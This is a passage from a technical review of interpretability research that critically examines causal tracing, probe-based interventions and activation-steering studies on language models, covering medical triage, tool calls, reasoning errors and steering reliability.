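Ceilings cause the same problem as floors, and a ceiling may have contributed to a well-known result about editing models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, such as the city where a landmark stands. The researchers located each fact with *causal tracing*, which adds noise to the subject of the prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations at one place at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.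 The places with the largest effect seem to store the fact. The researchers then edited the weights at various layers to make the model give a false answer.

Editing worked no better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%. So even a measure based on interventions may not show where to intervene for a different purpose. Tracing finds places where restoring activations brings an answer back, but an edit can succeed by overwriting the answer anywhere along its route to the output.

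The correlations are hard to interpret, though, because nearly every edit worked, which left little variation for tracing to predict. On a scale where 1 is complete success, edits averaged 0.99 at layer 6 and above 0.96 at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing predicted success somewhat on this task, but choosing a good layer for all facts still worked better than following the tracing results for each one.

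### Checking the intervention itself

To test whether a model uses some information, an intervention must also change that information. Jayabahu removed the better probe's direction from the lying model, and the model's behavior did not change. But a newly trained probe could still read the bit perfectly from what remained, and removing up to eight directions didn't fully hide it either. The unchanged behavior therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the bit.

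*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines two scores for interventions on a model's representations. *Completeness* measures how fully an intervention changes the property it targets, and *selectivity* measures how well it leaves other properties unchanged. The researchers compute both using *validation probes*, which they train on separate data and don't use to design the intervention.

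Suppose the target is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the intervention tries to turn singular into plural, its completeness is the probability that the validation probe then gives to "plural". If it tries to erase the property, the ideal reading is 0.5, and

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

A reading of 0.9 after erasure gives a completeness of 0.2. For selectivity, suppose a probe for an unrelated property moves from 0.7 to 0.6. It could have moved by at most 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.7, or 0.86. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. Here the harmonic mean is 0.32, while the ordinary average would be 0.53.

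One study tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The verb should depend on the grammatical number of "boy", not "keys". At the final layer, the two erasure methods had completeness scores of about 0.3. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as one of the erasure methods but pushes activations to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries instead of removing the differences they detect, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

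BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep brought that close to zero at most settings, as expected if the model relies on the subject's grammatical number. Erasure had weaker and less consistent effects, so a researcher who tried only erasure might have concluded that BERT made little use of the subject's number. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure does badly because every English subject is either singular or plural, so activations with number erased don't correspond to anything the model has processed.

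High scores don't guarantee a change in behavior, because the scores come from probes too. In the toy model where only h₂ set off the alarm, a validation probe would probably also read danger from h₁. A push along h₁ could then score perfectly on both checks without changing any alarm.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, design their intervention from the model's output instead of from a probe. To make a model prefer "are" to "is", they push its final-layer activations in the direction that most quickly raises the logit of "are" relative to that of "is". They use validation probes only to score the intervention. On sentences like those in the BERT study, their method had a combined score of 0.87 in Llama-3-8B, where AlterRep had 0.77, and 0.89 in Pythia-70M, where AlterRep had 0.49. It also usually did better than AlterRep on other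 kinds of sentence, with some clear exceptions.

A push along the output's gradient is certain to move the logits towards the chosen word, so these scores test whether the probes' readings change to match. This reverses the usual test, which is certain to change the reading and checks whether the answer changes too.

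## Steering experiments that tried to correct decisions

Steering that changes a model's answers may still not improve its accuracy, because it can make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones. Experiments that try to correct decisions therefore need counts of both the errors corrected and the right answers lost.

### Four methods for missed emergencies

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of making models catch more of the 144 dangerous cases among their 400 patient messages. One method used Steerling-8B, a model that sends part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The other three used Qwen 2.5 7B, whose replies had flagged 65 of the dangerous cases.

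In Steerling-8B, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger and fixed their strengths at values from 0 to 1. Oddly, the best setting was 0, which switches the danger concepts off.

For the second method, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's activations at layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with dangerous cases. They then set the top 20 features to their average strength in correctly flagged cases, or to twice that.

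The last two methods differ mainly in the layer where the researchers intervened. In both, they subtracted the average activation for missed cases from the average for detected cases and pushed the activations along the resulting direction. One method did this at layer 22, which the researchers chose using the *logit lens*, a technique that applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens they make most likely. The other did it at layer 23, where the danger probe was most accurate.

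| Intervention | Strength | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger concepts (Steerling-8B) | 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Autoencoder features | 1× or 2× | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Detected-minus-missed direction, layer 22 | 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Detected-minus-missed direction, layer 22 | 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
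| Detected-minus-missed direction, layer 23 | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Detected-minus-missed direction, layer 23 | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, layer 23 | 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, layer 23 | 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling-8B rows cover only the 132 dangerous cases that a physician wrote.

At the best of five strengths, steering raised detections from 65 to 80 of 144 (45% to 56%). It corrected 19 of the 79 original misses, left the other 60 in place, and turned 4 detections into misses. If steering were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur only about 0.3% of the time, though this figure doesn't account for choosing the best result.

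None of the Qwen experiments steered along the direction that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The detected-minus-missed direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with that direction. The study therefore tests several ways of correcting the model, but it doesn't directly test whether the model uses the information the danger probe detects.

### How large the gap was

A fairer comparison than the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues report is possible, because yes-or-no replies have an AUROC too. It is the average of the share of dangerous cases flagged and the share of harmless cases left alone. Qwen flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases, so its replies score

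(0.451 + 0.844)/2 ≈ 0.65

The gap between this and the probe's 0.982 is 33 points.

A classifier that recognised only the source of each message would score 0.83, higher than the model's score. The study splits the model's replies by source but not the probe's readings, so the probe's exact performance within each half is unknown.

The probe's overall AUROC of 0.982 still limits how poorly it could have done on the physician's half. The 144 dangerous and 256 harmless cases form 36,864 pairs, and the probe ranked fewer than 700 of them wrongly. Even if all of those errors fell among the 8,976 pairs within the physician's half, its AUROC there would be about 0.92. The model's replies score only 0.57 on the same half, so the source of the messages can't explain the whole gap between the probe and the replies. The real messages provide much weaker evidence because they include only 12 dangerous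 cases, and by the same arithmetic the probe's AUROC on them could be as low as 0.7.

A probe may also detect a danger that the model's reply misses even if the model doesn't "know" about it. The researchers trained the probe on physicians' labels for cases like the test cases, whereas they gave the model only a general instruction to look for hazards. At layer 0, before the model has done much processing, a probe on the average activation across a message already reached an AUROC of 0.96. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be vocabulary, such as the names of drugs and symptoms.

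The number of misses is also uncertain. The researchers counted a reply as an alarm if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". Qwen was addressing a care coordinator, so it often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which didn't count. A refined list of phrases raised detections from 65 to 105, which suggests that about half of the 79 misses already contained suitable advice. In addition, 21 of the dangerous cases were about privacy, and it would be strange to recommend urgent medical care for those.

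Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered replies equally. But they also used the original phrase list to sort cases into detected and missed, and computed the steering direction from those two groups. That direction may partly reflect how Qwen phrases its advice, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes only in wording.

### Changes with other possible causes

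Before steering, Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so its decisions depended little on whether a case was dangerous. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes it as a base model, one not trained further to follow instructions, which may be why it did so badly.

The baseline replies were also random samples from the model's probabilities, so a second sample could differ from the first without any intervention. If Steerling-8B flagged 36% of the physician's dangerous cases purely at random, a second run would "correct" 36% of the misses and "lose" 64% of the detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and lost 62% of the detections, close to what resampling alone would produce. The result provides little evidence about whether concept steering could correct a model that understood the task.

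Information about danger may also reach Steerling's output through parts of the model that the researchers didn't edit. They edited only named concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* says the model also has about 100,000 concepts that it learned by itself and a residual for whatever remains.

In the last two Qwen experiments, the steered runs always chose the most probable next token, while the baseline replies were sampled randomly. This difference in decoding alone could change some decisions. At strength 1, steering along any of the three directions, including the random one, changed between 10 and 14 of the 144 decisions and added as many detections as it removed. A run at strength 0 with the steered runs' decoding method would show how many of those changes came from decoding.

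In the autoencoder experiment, by contrast, none of the 432 decisions changed across the two danger conditions and the random control. If each had even a 1% chance of changing, the chance of seeing no changes would be about 1%. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, because residual connections let information bypass any single layer. However, their method rewrites the vector that all later layers receive, so no information can bypass the edit at that layer. The edit may have been too small to matter, or a bug may have kept it from reaching the model. The researchers don't report how far the activations or logits moved, so their result is weak evidence about steering with such features.

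The autoencoder was trained on only 62,662 activation vectors, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. The researchers also chose features by their association with danger, not by their effect on the output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) examined 90 autoencoders in three language models and found only a weak rank correlation (0.298) between how interpretable an autoencoder's features were and how useful it was for steering.

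Steering at strength 10 gave the study's most promising result, but it has no random control because the researchers ran out of their four-hour computing budget. At strength 5, the chosen direction gained 10 detections and a random one lost 6, so the choice of direction probably matters. However, the researchers computed the direction from the same 144 cases they tested it on. With 3,584 numbers for each case, even random labels would produce a direction that separates the cases used to compute it. The result therefore needs to be repeated on new cases.

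The largest omission in the steering results is false alarms, because the results cover only dangerous cases. A push that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everyone would also correct misses. At strength 10, the push set off an alarm in 24% of the missed dangerous cases. If it set off alarms at the same rate in the 216 harmless cases that Qwen had handled correctly, it would create 52 false alarms along with the 15 extra detections.

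### A gate against false alarms

In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured what steering does to cases that need no intervention. They studied AI agents that use tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, by writing a specially formatted function call. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe at layer 18 separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.9996. Yet the model called a tool for only 11 of 96 test requests that needed one, and for 14 of 96 that didn't. (These counts are calculated from the published rates.) The researchers call this mismatch a "representation-behavior gap".

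They steered the model once, at the last token of the prompt. Their direction v combines two differences between average activations, one for all requests and one for the request's domain, such as mathematics or translation. A probe then controls a *gate*, g, which sets the sign of the push:

h′ = h + gαv

The value of g is +1 if the probe gives a high probability that the request needs a tool, −1 if it gives a low probability, and 0 in between, which leaves the activations unchanged. The following results are for α = 4.

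| Condition | Tool calls when needed (of 96) | Tool calls when not needed (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 |
| Gated steering | 34 | 5 |
| Steering without the gate | 35 | 48 |
| Random direction | 10 | 8 |

Gated steering clearly improved the decisions, and a random direction of the same length did not reproduce the gain in needed calls. In a separate test, a push of strength 1 along the general direction raised the logit of the token that starts a tool call by 0.84 on average. The opposite push lowered it by 0.94, and a push in a random direction changed it by 0.05. The model's output therefore depends on the general direction.

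Without the gate, the push produced about as many needed tool calls but more than three times as many unneeded ones. Counting only the requests that needed a tool, as the triage study counted only dangerous cases, would have missed this increase.

The gate is a separate classifier, a probe with nearly perfect accuracy on this task, so much of the improvement comes from using its output to set the direction of the push. The push itself has a rather weak effect, since the model still failed to call a tool for 62 of the 96 requests that needed one. Because the probe is so accurate, a developer could instead have software insert the start of a tool call whenever the probe's reading is high. Steering also reduced the share of calls with a valid tool name from 96% to 74%.

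A probe can be accurate even when the model has no unfulfilled intention to call a tool. In a smaller model from the study, a version of Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.9994, but the model never called a tool, with or without steering. The requests themselves differ, and a model's activations can reflect that difference even if the model cannot use tools.

### Errors in longer reasoning

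Whether a model calls a tool depends mostly on a choice at the start of its reply. Reasoning errors can arise anywhere in hundreds of tokens, so they are harder to correct with a fixed steering adjustment.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct "overthinking" errors in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times. Liu labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model had answered the same question correctly at least six times. More than 99% of wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. These errors seem like good candidates for correction because the model can already produce the right answer.

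The overthinking probe was far less accurate than the triage and tool probes. It separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing "other". It detected 34% of overthinking cases, and its balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 62.3%. (The abstract mistakenly gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy.) A different probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers, reached 81.5%.

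Both probes read the activations at the last token of a finished answer. A probe for overthinking that read the activations at the end of the prompt reached a balanced accuracy of only 54.4% (guessing gives 50%). Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is answering, which may be too late for steering to help.

Liu tested 29 steering configurations, most of them on all 1,273 questions in the test set. The directions came from differences between averages, from probe weights, from activations at the end of the prompt, and from combinations of several directions. Some configurations steered up to five layers at once.

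None of the configurations significantly improved accuracy, and the largest gain was 1.8 percentage points. Seven significantly reduced it, although the abstract describes all the effects as close to zero. The largest drop, 12.1 points, came from adding a direction that points from wrong answers towards right ones and is common to several kinds of error.

Unlike the autoencoder edit in the triage study, these pushes clearly affected the model's answers. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, between 38% and 56% of answers changed. One push aimed at the particular type of error corrected 32% of the wrong answers but made 17% of the right ones wrong. Because about 65% of the answers had been right, each effect changed about 11% of all answers, and the two cancelled out.

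For that push, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.4, so a small benefit remains possible. Liu argues that 29 failures together make a gain of 2.5 points extremely unlikely, but he treats the configurations as independent tests, although they share the same questions and many of their directions are closely related. Nine configurations on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also changed accuracy by less than a point, which adds some support.

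To check that the software worked, Liu used the same code to make Llama refuse requests. On 50 borderline requests, the number of refusals rose from 4 to as many as 9. This shows that the code can change behavior in the intended direction, but not that the settings in the medical experiments were well chosen. The refusal test used layers 26 to 28 and pushes of up to 6, whereas the medical experiments on Llama used layers 11 to 19 and pushes of at most 3.

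The probes and averages may have found the wrong directions. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) addressed this possibility with a model of only 3 million parameters, trained on an arithmetic game. The model receives six numbers and a target, combines the numbers step by step, and can go back to an earlier state when it reaches a dead end. A computer can check whether the target is still reachable from any given state, so the researchers knew exactly when the model's reasoning was on track.

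By the end of an attempt, probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers steered with probe directions, with differences between averages, and with directions they optimized to make a correct final answer more likely. None of the three consistently helped, even the last, which doesn't depend on a probe.

Steering the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens, corrected at most 5 of 256 answers in any setting. One setting that corrected 5 also made 4 correct answers wrong, and another made 3 wrong. The first setting's net gain of 1 in 256 is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 3. When steering was applied more often, it changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. A vector can therefore make the text of a correct answer more probable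 during optimization without helping the model find that answer in a new attempt.

### Overlap between error and reasoning

Liu suggests that steering failed because the direction that marks an error overlaps with directions the model needs for reasoning, a problem called *entanglement*. This problem also occurred in the toy model whose alarm score and reading level depended on the same number.

To measure the overlap, Liu computed a direction v for each of three kinds of error: overthinking, wrong facts and broken logic. Each v is the average activation for correct answers minus the average for that kind of error. The average of the three gives a shared direction, and the *specificity ratio* is

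specificity = (length of the part of v outside the shared direction)² / (length of v)²

Suppose the shared direction lies along the first axis and v = (0.94, 0.34), which has a length of about 1. The specificity of v is then 0.34², or about 0.12. For overthinking, the specificity was 0.119, so about 88% of v's squared length lay along the shared direction.

By itself, this number doesn't show an overlap with reasoning. The overthinking direction is one of the three that make up the shared direction, so some overlap is inevitable. If three directions have length one and the same cosine c with each other, the specificity of each is

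1 − (1 + 2c)/3

The average cosine was 0.82, which gives a ratio of 0.12. The ratio therefore adds little to what the cosine already shows, which is that the three kinds of error differ from correct answers in similar ways.

The refusal direction had a specificity of 0.999, and Liu proposes that high specificity may help identify directions that can steer. But the average used in that comparison excluded refusal. Including refusal lowers its specificity to 0.851 and raises overthinking's to 0.335. Refusal still scores higher, but two examples can't establish a rule, as Liu acknowledges.

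Interventions provide better evidence of entanglement. Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 corrected 131 answers and spoiled 177, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = .010). On a subset of 300 questions, erasing each of ten random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, and none did as much damage as erasing the overthinking direction. (The abstract calls the method LEACE, but a footnote explains that it was a simpler projection.)

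The random directions are a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average only 1/4,096 of the variation in the activations, so erasing it removes almost nothing. A better control would erase an unrelated direction with as much variation as the overthinking direction.

The 12.1-point loss from adding the shared direction may also have occurred because Liu computed that direction from the ends of finished answers but added it while the model was still reasoning. A shared direction computed from the end of the prompt, added at the same layer and strength, caused no such loss. Steering also pushed answers towards one multiple-choice option, so a bias towards that letter may explain some of the loss.

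Even if the damage from erasure is specific, it has two possible explanations. The direction may overlap with something else the model depends on, or the model may depend on the direction itself. Liu accepts that the data can't distinguish between them. If the second explanation is right, the model would be using the direction causally, even though adding more of it doesn't correct errors.

Liu did slightly better by training a small network to calculate a different change for each activation vector, moving overthinking cases towards the average for correct answers. This halved the distance between the averages for overthinking cases and correct answers but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104 (p = .025). The gain needs replication, because the unsteered model's accuracy varied by more than 3 points between runs.

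### Using the signal to abstain

A signal that fails to steer a model can still help decide which answers to trust. Liu trained another probe, at layer 21, to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones after the model had finished answering. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out attempts at the training questions and 0.610 on the test questions, where the model wrote its answers with less randomness. The best uncertainty score computed from the model's output probabilities reached 0.569.

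Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest readings raised accuracy from 66.8% on all answers to 72.3% on the rest. However, about 300 of the roughly 509 withheld answers were correct.

Like any monitor, this probe only has to rank cases, so it can use the consequences of an error as well as its causes. It can also run after the answer is complete, so late signals are as useful as early ones. Monitoring leaves the activations unchanged, so it does no harm if the probe's direction overlaps with those used for reasoning.

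Asking the model to state its confidence produced a slightly higher AUROC, 0.635, but unlike the probe, the altered prompt changed the model's answers and lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points.

The same probe readings can also improve the final answer when the model makes several attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest reading out of ten gave 70.7% accuracy, 5.3 points more than a single attempt. A majority vote among ten attempts reached 72.7% without using any internal measure. With three attempts, the probe's choice was right 70.6% of the time and the majority vote 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .17).

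## How steering effects vary across inputs and conversations

In Liu's medical experiments, one steering intervention corrected about 11% of all answers and turned about 11% from right to wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An invented example with ten inputs shows that a good average can also hide failures.

### Ten questions and one average

Suppose researchers want a model to answer "yes" more often to ten questions, so they add the same vector to its activations each time. The model's preference is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and it answers "yes" whenever the preference is above zero.

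| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −4.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −3.5 | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Change | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| After | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Steering has no effect on question 7 and moves questions 8, 9 and 10 the wrong way, even though the average change of +0.7 suggests that it works. The number of "yes" answers falls from five to four because the model gains one on question 2 and loses one each on questions 8 and 10.

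Stronger steering may not help. If the changes are proportional to the steering strength, doubling it raises the average to +1.4 but also moves the last three questions twice as far in the wrong direction, and the model still answers "yes" only four times.

Steering makes the same change to the model's representation for every input, but its effect depends on the gradient of the output, which can differ between inputs.

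### How often steering goes the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that some behaviors were much harder to steer than others, largely regardless of the model, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, looked for the reasons in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The thesis uses *contrastive activation addition*, which builds a vector from questions with two possible answers. For short-sightedness, one question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. Braun ran the model on the question with the short-sighted answer filled in, then with the patient one, and recorded the activations at the answer letter in layer 13. The steering vector is the average difference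 over n such questions:

s = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ comes from the answer that shows the behavior and hᵢ⁻ from the other answer. Braun used 250 questions for each of 36 behaviors, then added s at the same layer while the model answered 500 new questions.

Steering moved the model's preference away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviors. For the six behaviors that were easiest to steer, the average change was 2.12 to 3.15 logits, depending on the prompts Braun used to build the vector, and the preference moved the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. For the six hardest, it moved the wrong way on about half, as we would expect from a vector unrelated to the behavior.

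Braun tried seven kinds of training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none made steering reliable. With each kind, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. The resulting vectors could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but behaviors that were hard to steer with one vector were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the difficulty comes from how the model represents a behavior, which a single direction may approximate poorly. Braun tested only one model and used multiple-choice questions.

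### Predicting where steering will work

Two properties of the training activations predicted success. The first is *directional agreement*, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. When the differences disagree, they partly cancel, and their average is short. If they all have the same length L, then

‖s‖ = L × average cosine

For the behaviors that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5 between them and the vector. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25.

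The second predictor is how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun measures this with d′, which uses the same formula as the effect size d.

Both predictors correlated significantly with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. The correlation between agreement and average effect is partly due to vector length. Low agreement makes the steering vector s shorter, and Braun added s without rescaling it, so low agreement also meant a smaller change to the model's activations. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because shortening a small vector weakens its effect without reversing it.

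Separation along some other direction is less informative. A logistic regression classifier separated the two sets almost completely, even for behaviors that were hard to steer, but Braun trained it on those same 1,000 activation vectors. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the separation means little, as with the steering direction in the triage study.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of s divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. It correlated at .76 with the effect of steering, and at .74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Here too, a longer vector may raise both the ratio and the steering effect. They measured only the average effect, so a user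 can't tell from their result how many inputs will move the wrong way.

Steering also depends on how closely a concept's representation lines up with the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores this alignment. Across 24 families of concepts, the score had rank correlations of .86 to .91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear measure detected all five families of factual concepts, but their output alignment was zero and steering had no effect.

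Even with a good steering direction, a fixed strength can be too weak for one request and too strong for another. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts with 50 prompts on three small models and found that the range of effective strengths varied substantially with the concept, the prompt and the steering method. Surface features, such as emoji use or punctuation, were harder to steer than more abstract concepts.

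### Reversal during a conversation

A vector's effect can also change within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Some training examples followed an "opposite day" prompt, so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the prompt called for.

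The researchers then inserted ready-made dialogues before the questions. In one, the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In another, it discusses its own consciousness. After each dialogue, the probe scored incorrect answers to questions on that topic as more factual than correct ones, while its scores for general questions stayed roughly the same.

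The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% after the chakra dialogue, and its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% to 36% after the other dialogue. Accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe's readings therefore remained somewhat connected to the model's answers even after the readings no longer matched the truth.

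Lampinen and colleagues steered along a different direction, computed from activations just before the answer. Without a preceding dialogue, steering made the model more likely to answer "yes", which was the correct answer to half the questions. After the chakra dialogue, the same steering made "no" more likely. For the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with and without the dialogue, even though the factuality probe's readings had reversed there too. So we can't predict from a reversed reading along one direction whether the effect of steering along another will reverse.

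The formula y = cu reproduces the reversal if y is the preference for "yes" and c is 1 without the dialogue and −1 after it. Increasing u by 2 then raises y by 2 without the dialogue and lowers y by 2 after it. The average effect is zero, although the model uses u in both cases.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing. When they replayed a conversation in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories clearly labeled as fiction changed the readings much less. The steering reversal was observed in a single dialogue, which shows that reversals can happen but not how common they are.

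### Recovery while the push continues

A model can also start to follow a steering vector and then return to its task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering every token of the reply towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

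The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model split each reply into attempts wherever the reply explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved after a restart in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

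To look for a cause, McKenzie and colleagues found 26 autoencoder features whose activity differed between replies that matched their prompts and shuffled replies. Setting these features to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. If the trials were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Removing random features with similar frequency and strength gave a rate of 4.2%, which was not significantly different from 3.8%. On 20 new prompts, removing the original 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0% by between 30% and 45%.

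These features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries occurred without them. About half of the features were more active on relevant replies, and removing either half reduced recovery, so they don't form a simple detector of irrelevant text.

Reading irrelevant text can prompt a model to restart its answer, even if it doesn't detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the irrelevant opening of a steered reply and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of trials, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Continued steering made recovery harder. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of comparable trials, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

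Explicit restarts are too rare to explain much failed steering. Preventing all of them would have changed at most 3.8% of these replies. In the triage study, by contrast, even the best setting left 76% of the original misses uncorrected. Restarts can't explain Braun's results, because that study measured the preference at a single answer token, before the model could write a correction.

The rate depends on the setting. It peaked at 1.0% when every feature was steered at the same strength. It rose to 14.8% when the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. Silent recovery could be more common, but the metric doesn't count it. The researchers tried a second judge that did count it, but dropped that judge because its scores were too high. A human gave an average of 3.3 to replies that the judge had rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery. An opposing pathway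 inside the model could also cancel the steering without any trace in the text.

### Steering compared with prompting

Developers can often ask for the behavior they want. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

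score = 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
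| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The researchers introduced ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction to do both tasks. Three fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741 on steering.

How well a method detected concepts poorly predicted how well it steered. The difference between averages matched the linear probe at detecting concepts but scored more than twice as high on steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept, rather than by their labels, raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

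Many replies failed completely, which the averages don't show. A reply scores at least 1 if none of its three ratings is zero, and zero otherwise, so an average of 0.239 means that at least 76% of replies scored zero. For the linear probe, at least 90% did. With prompting, between 45% and 89% of replies scored above zero. A badly chosen strength probably doesn't explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept and picked the best one using separate instructions.

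In the later paper *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated autoencoders by relying on poor feature labels. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the features that measurably affected the output, and tuned the strength for each. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. They also point out that the comparison favors prompting, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

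Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, unlike ordinary steering, which pushes equally everywhere. They trained a replacement that sets the strength at each token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are parameters of a small probe that reads the current activations. The best versions compared favorably with prompting on *AxBench* and in steering the model's persona. As in *ASA*, the improvement comes partly from a learned rule about when to apply the steering vector.

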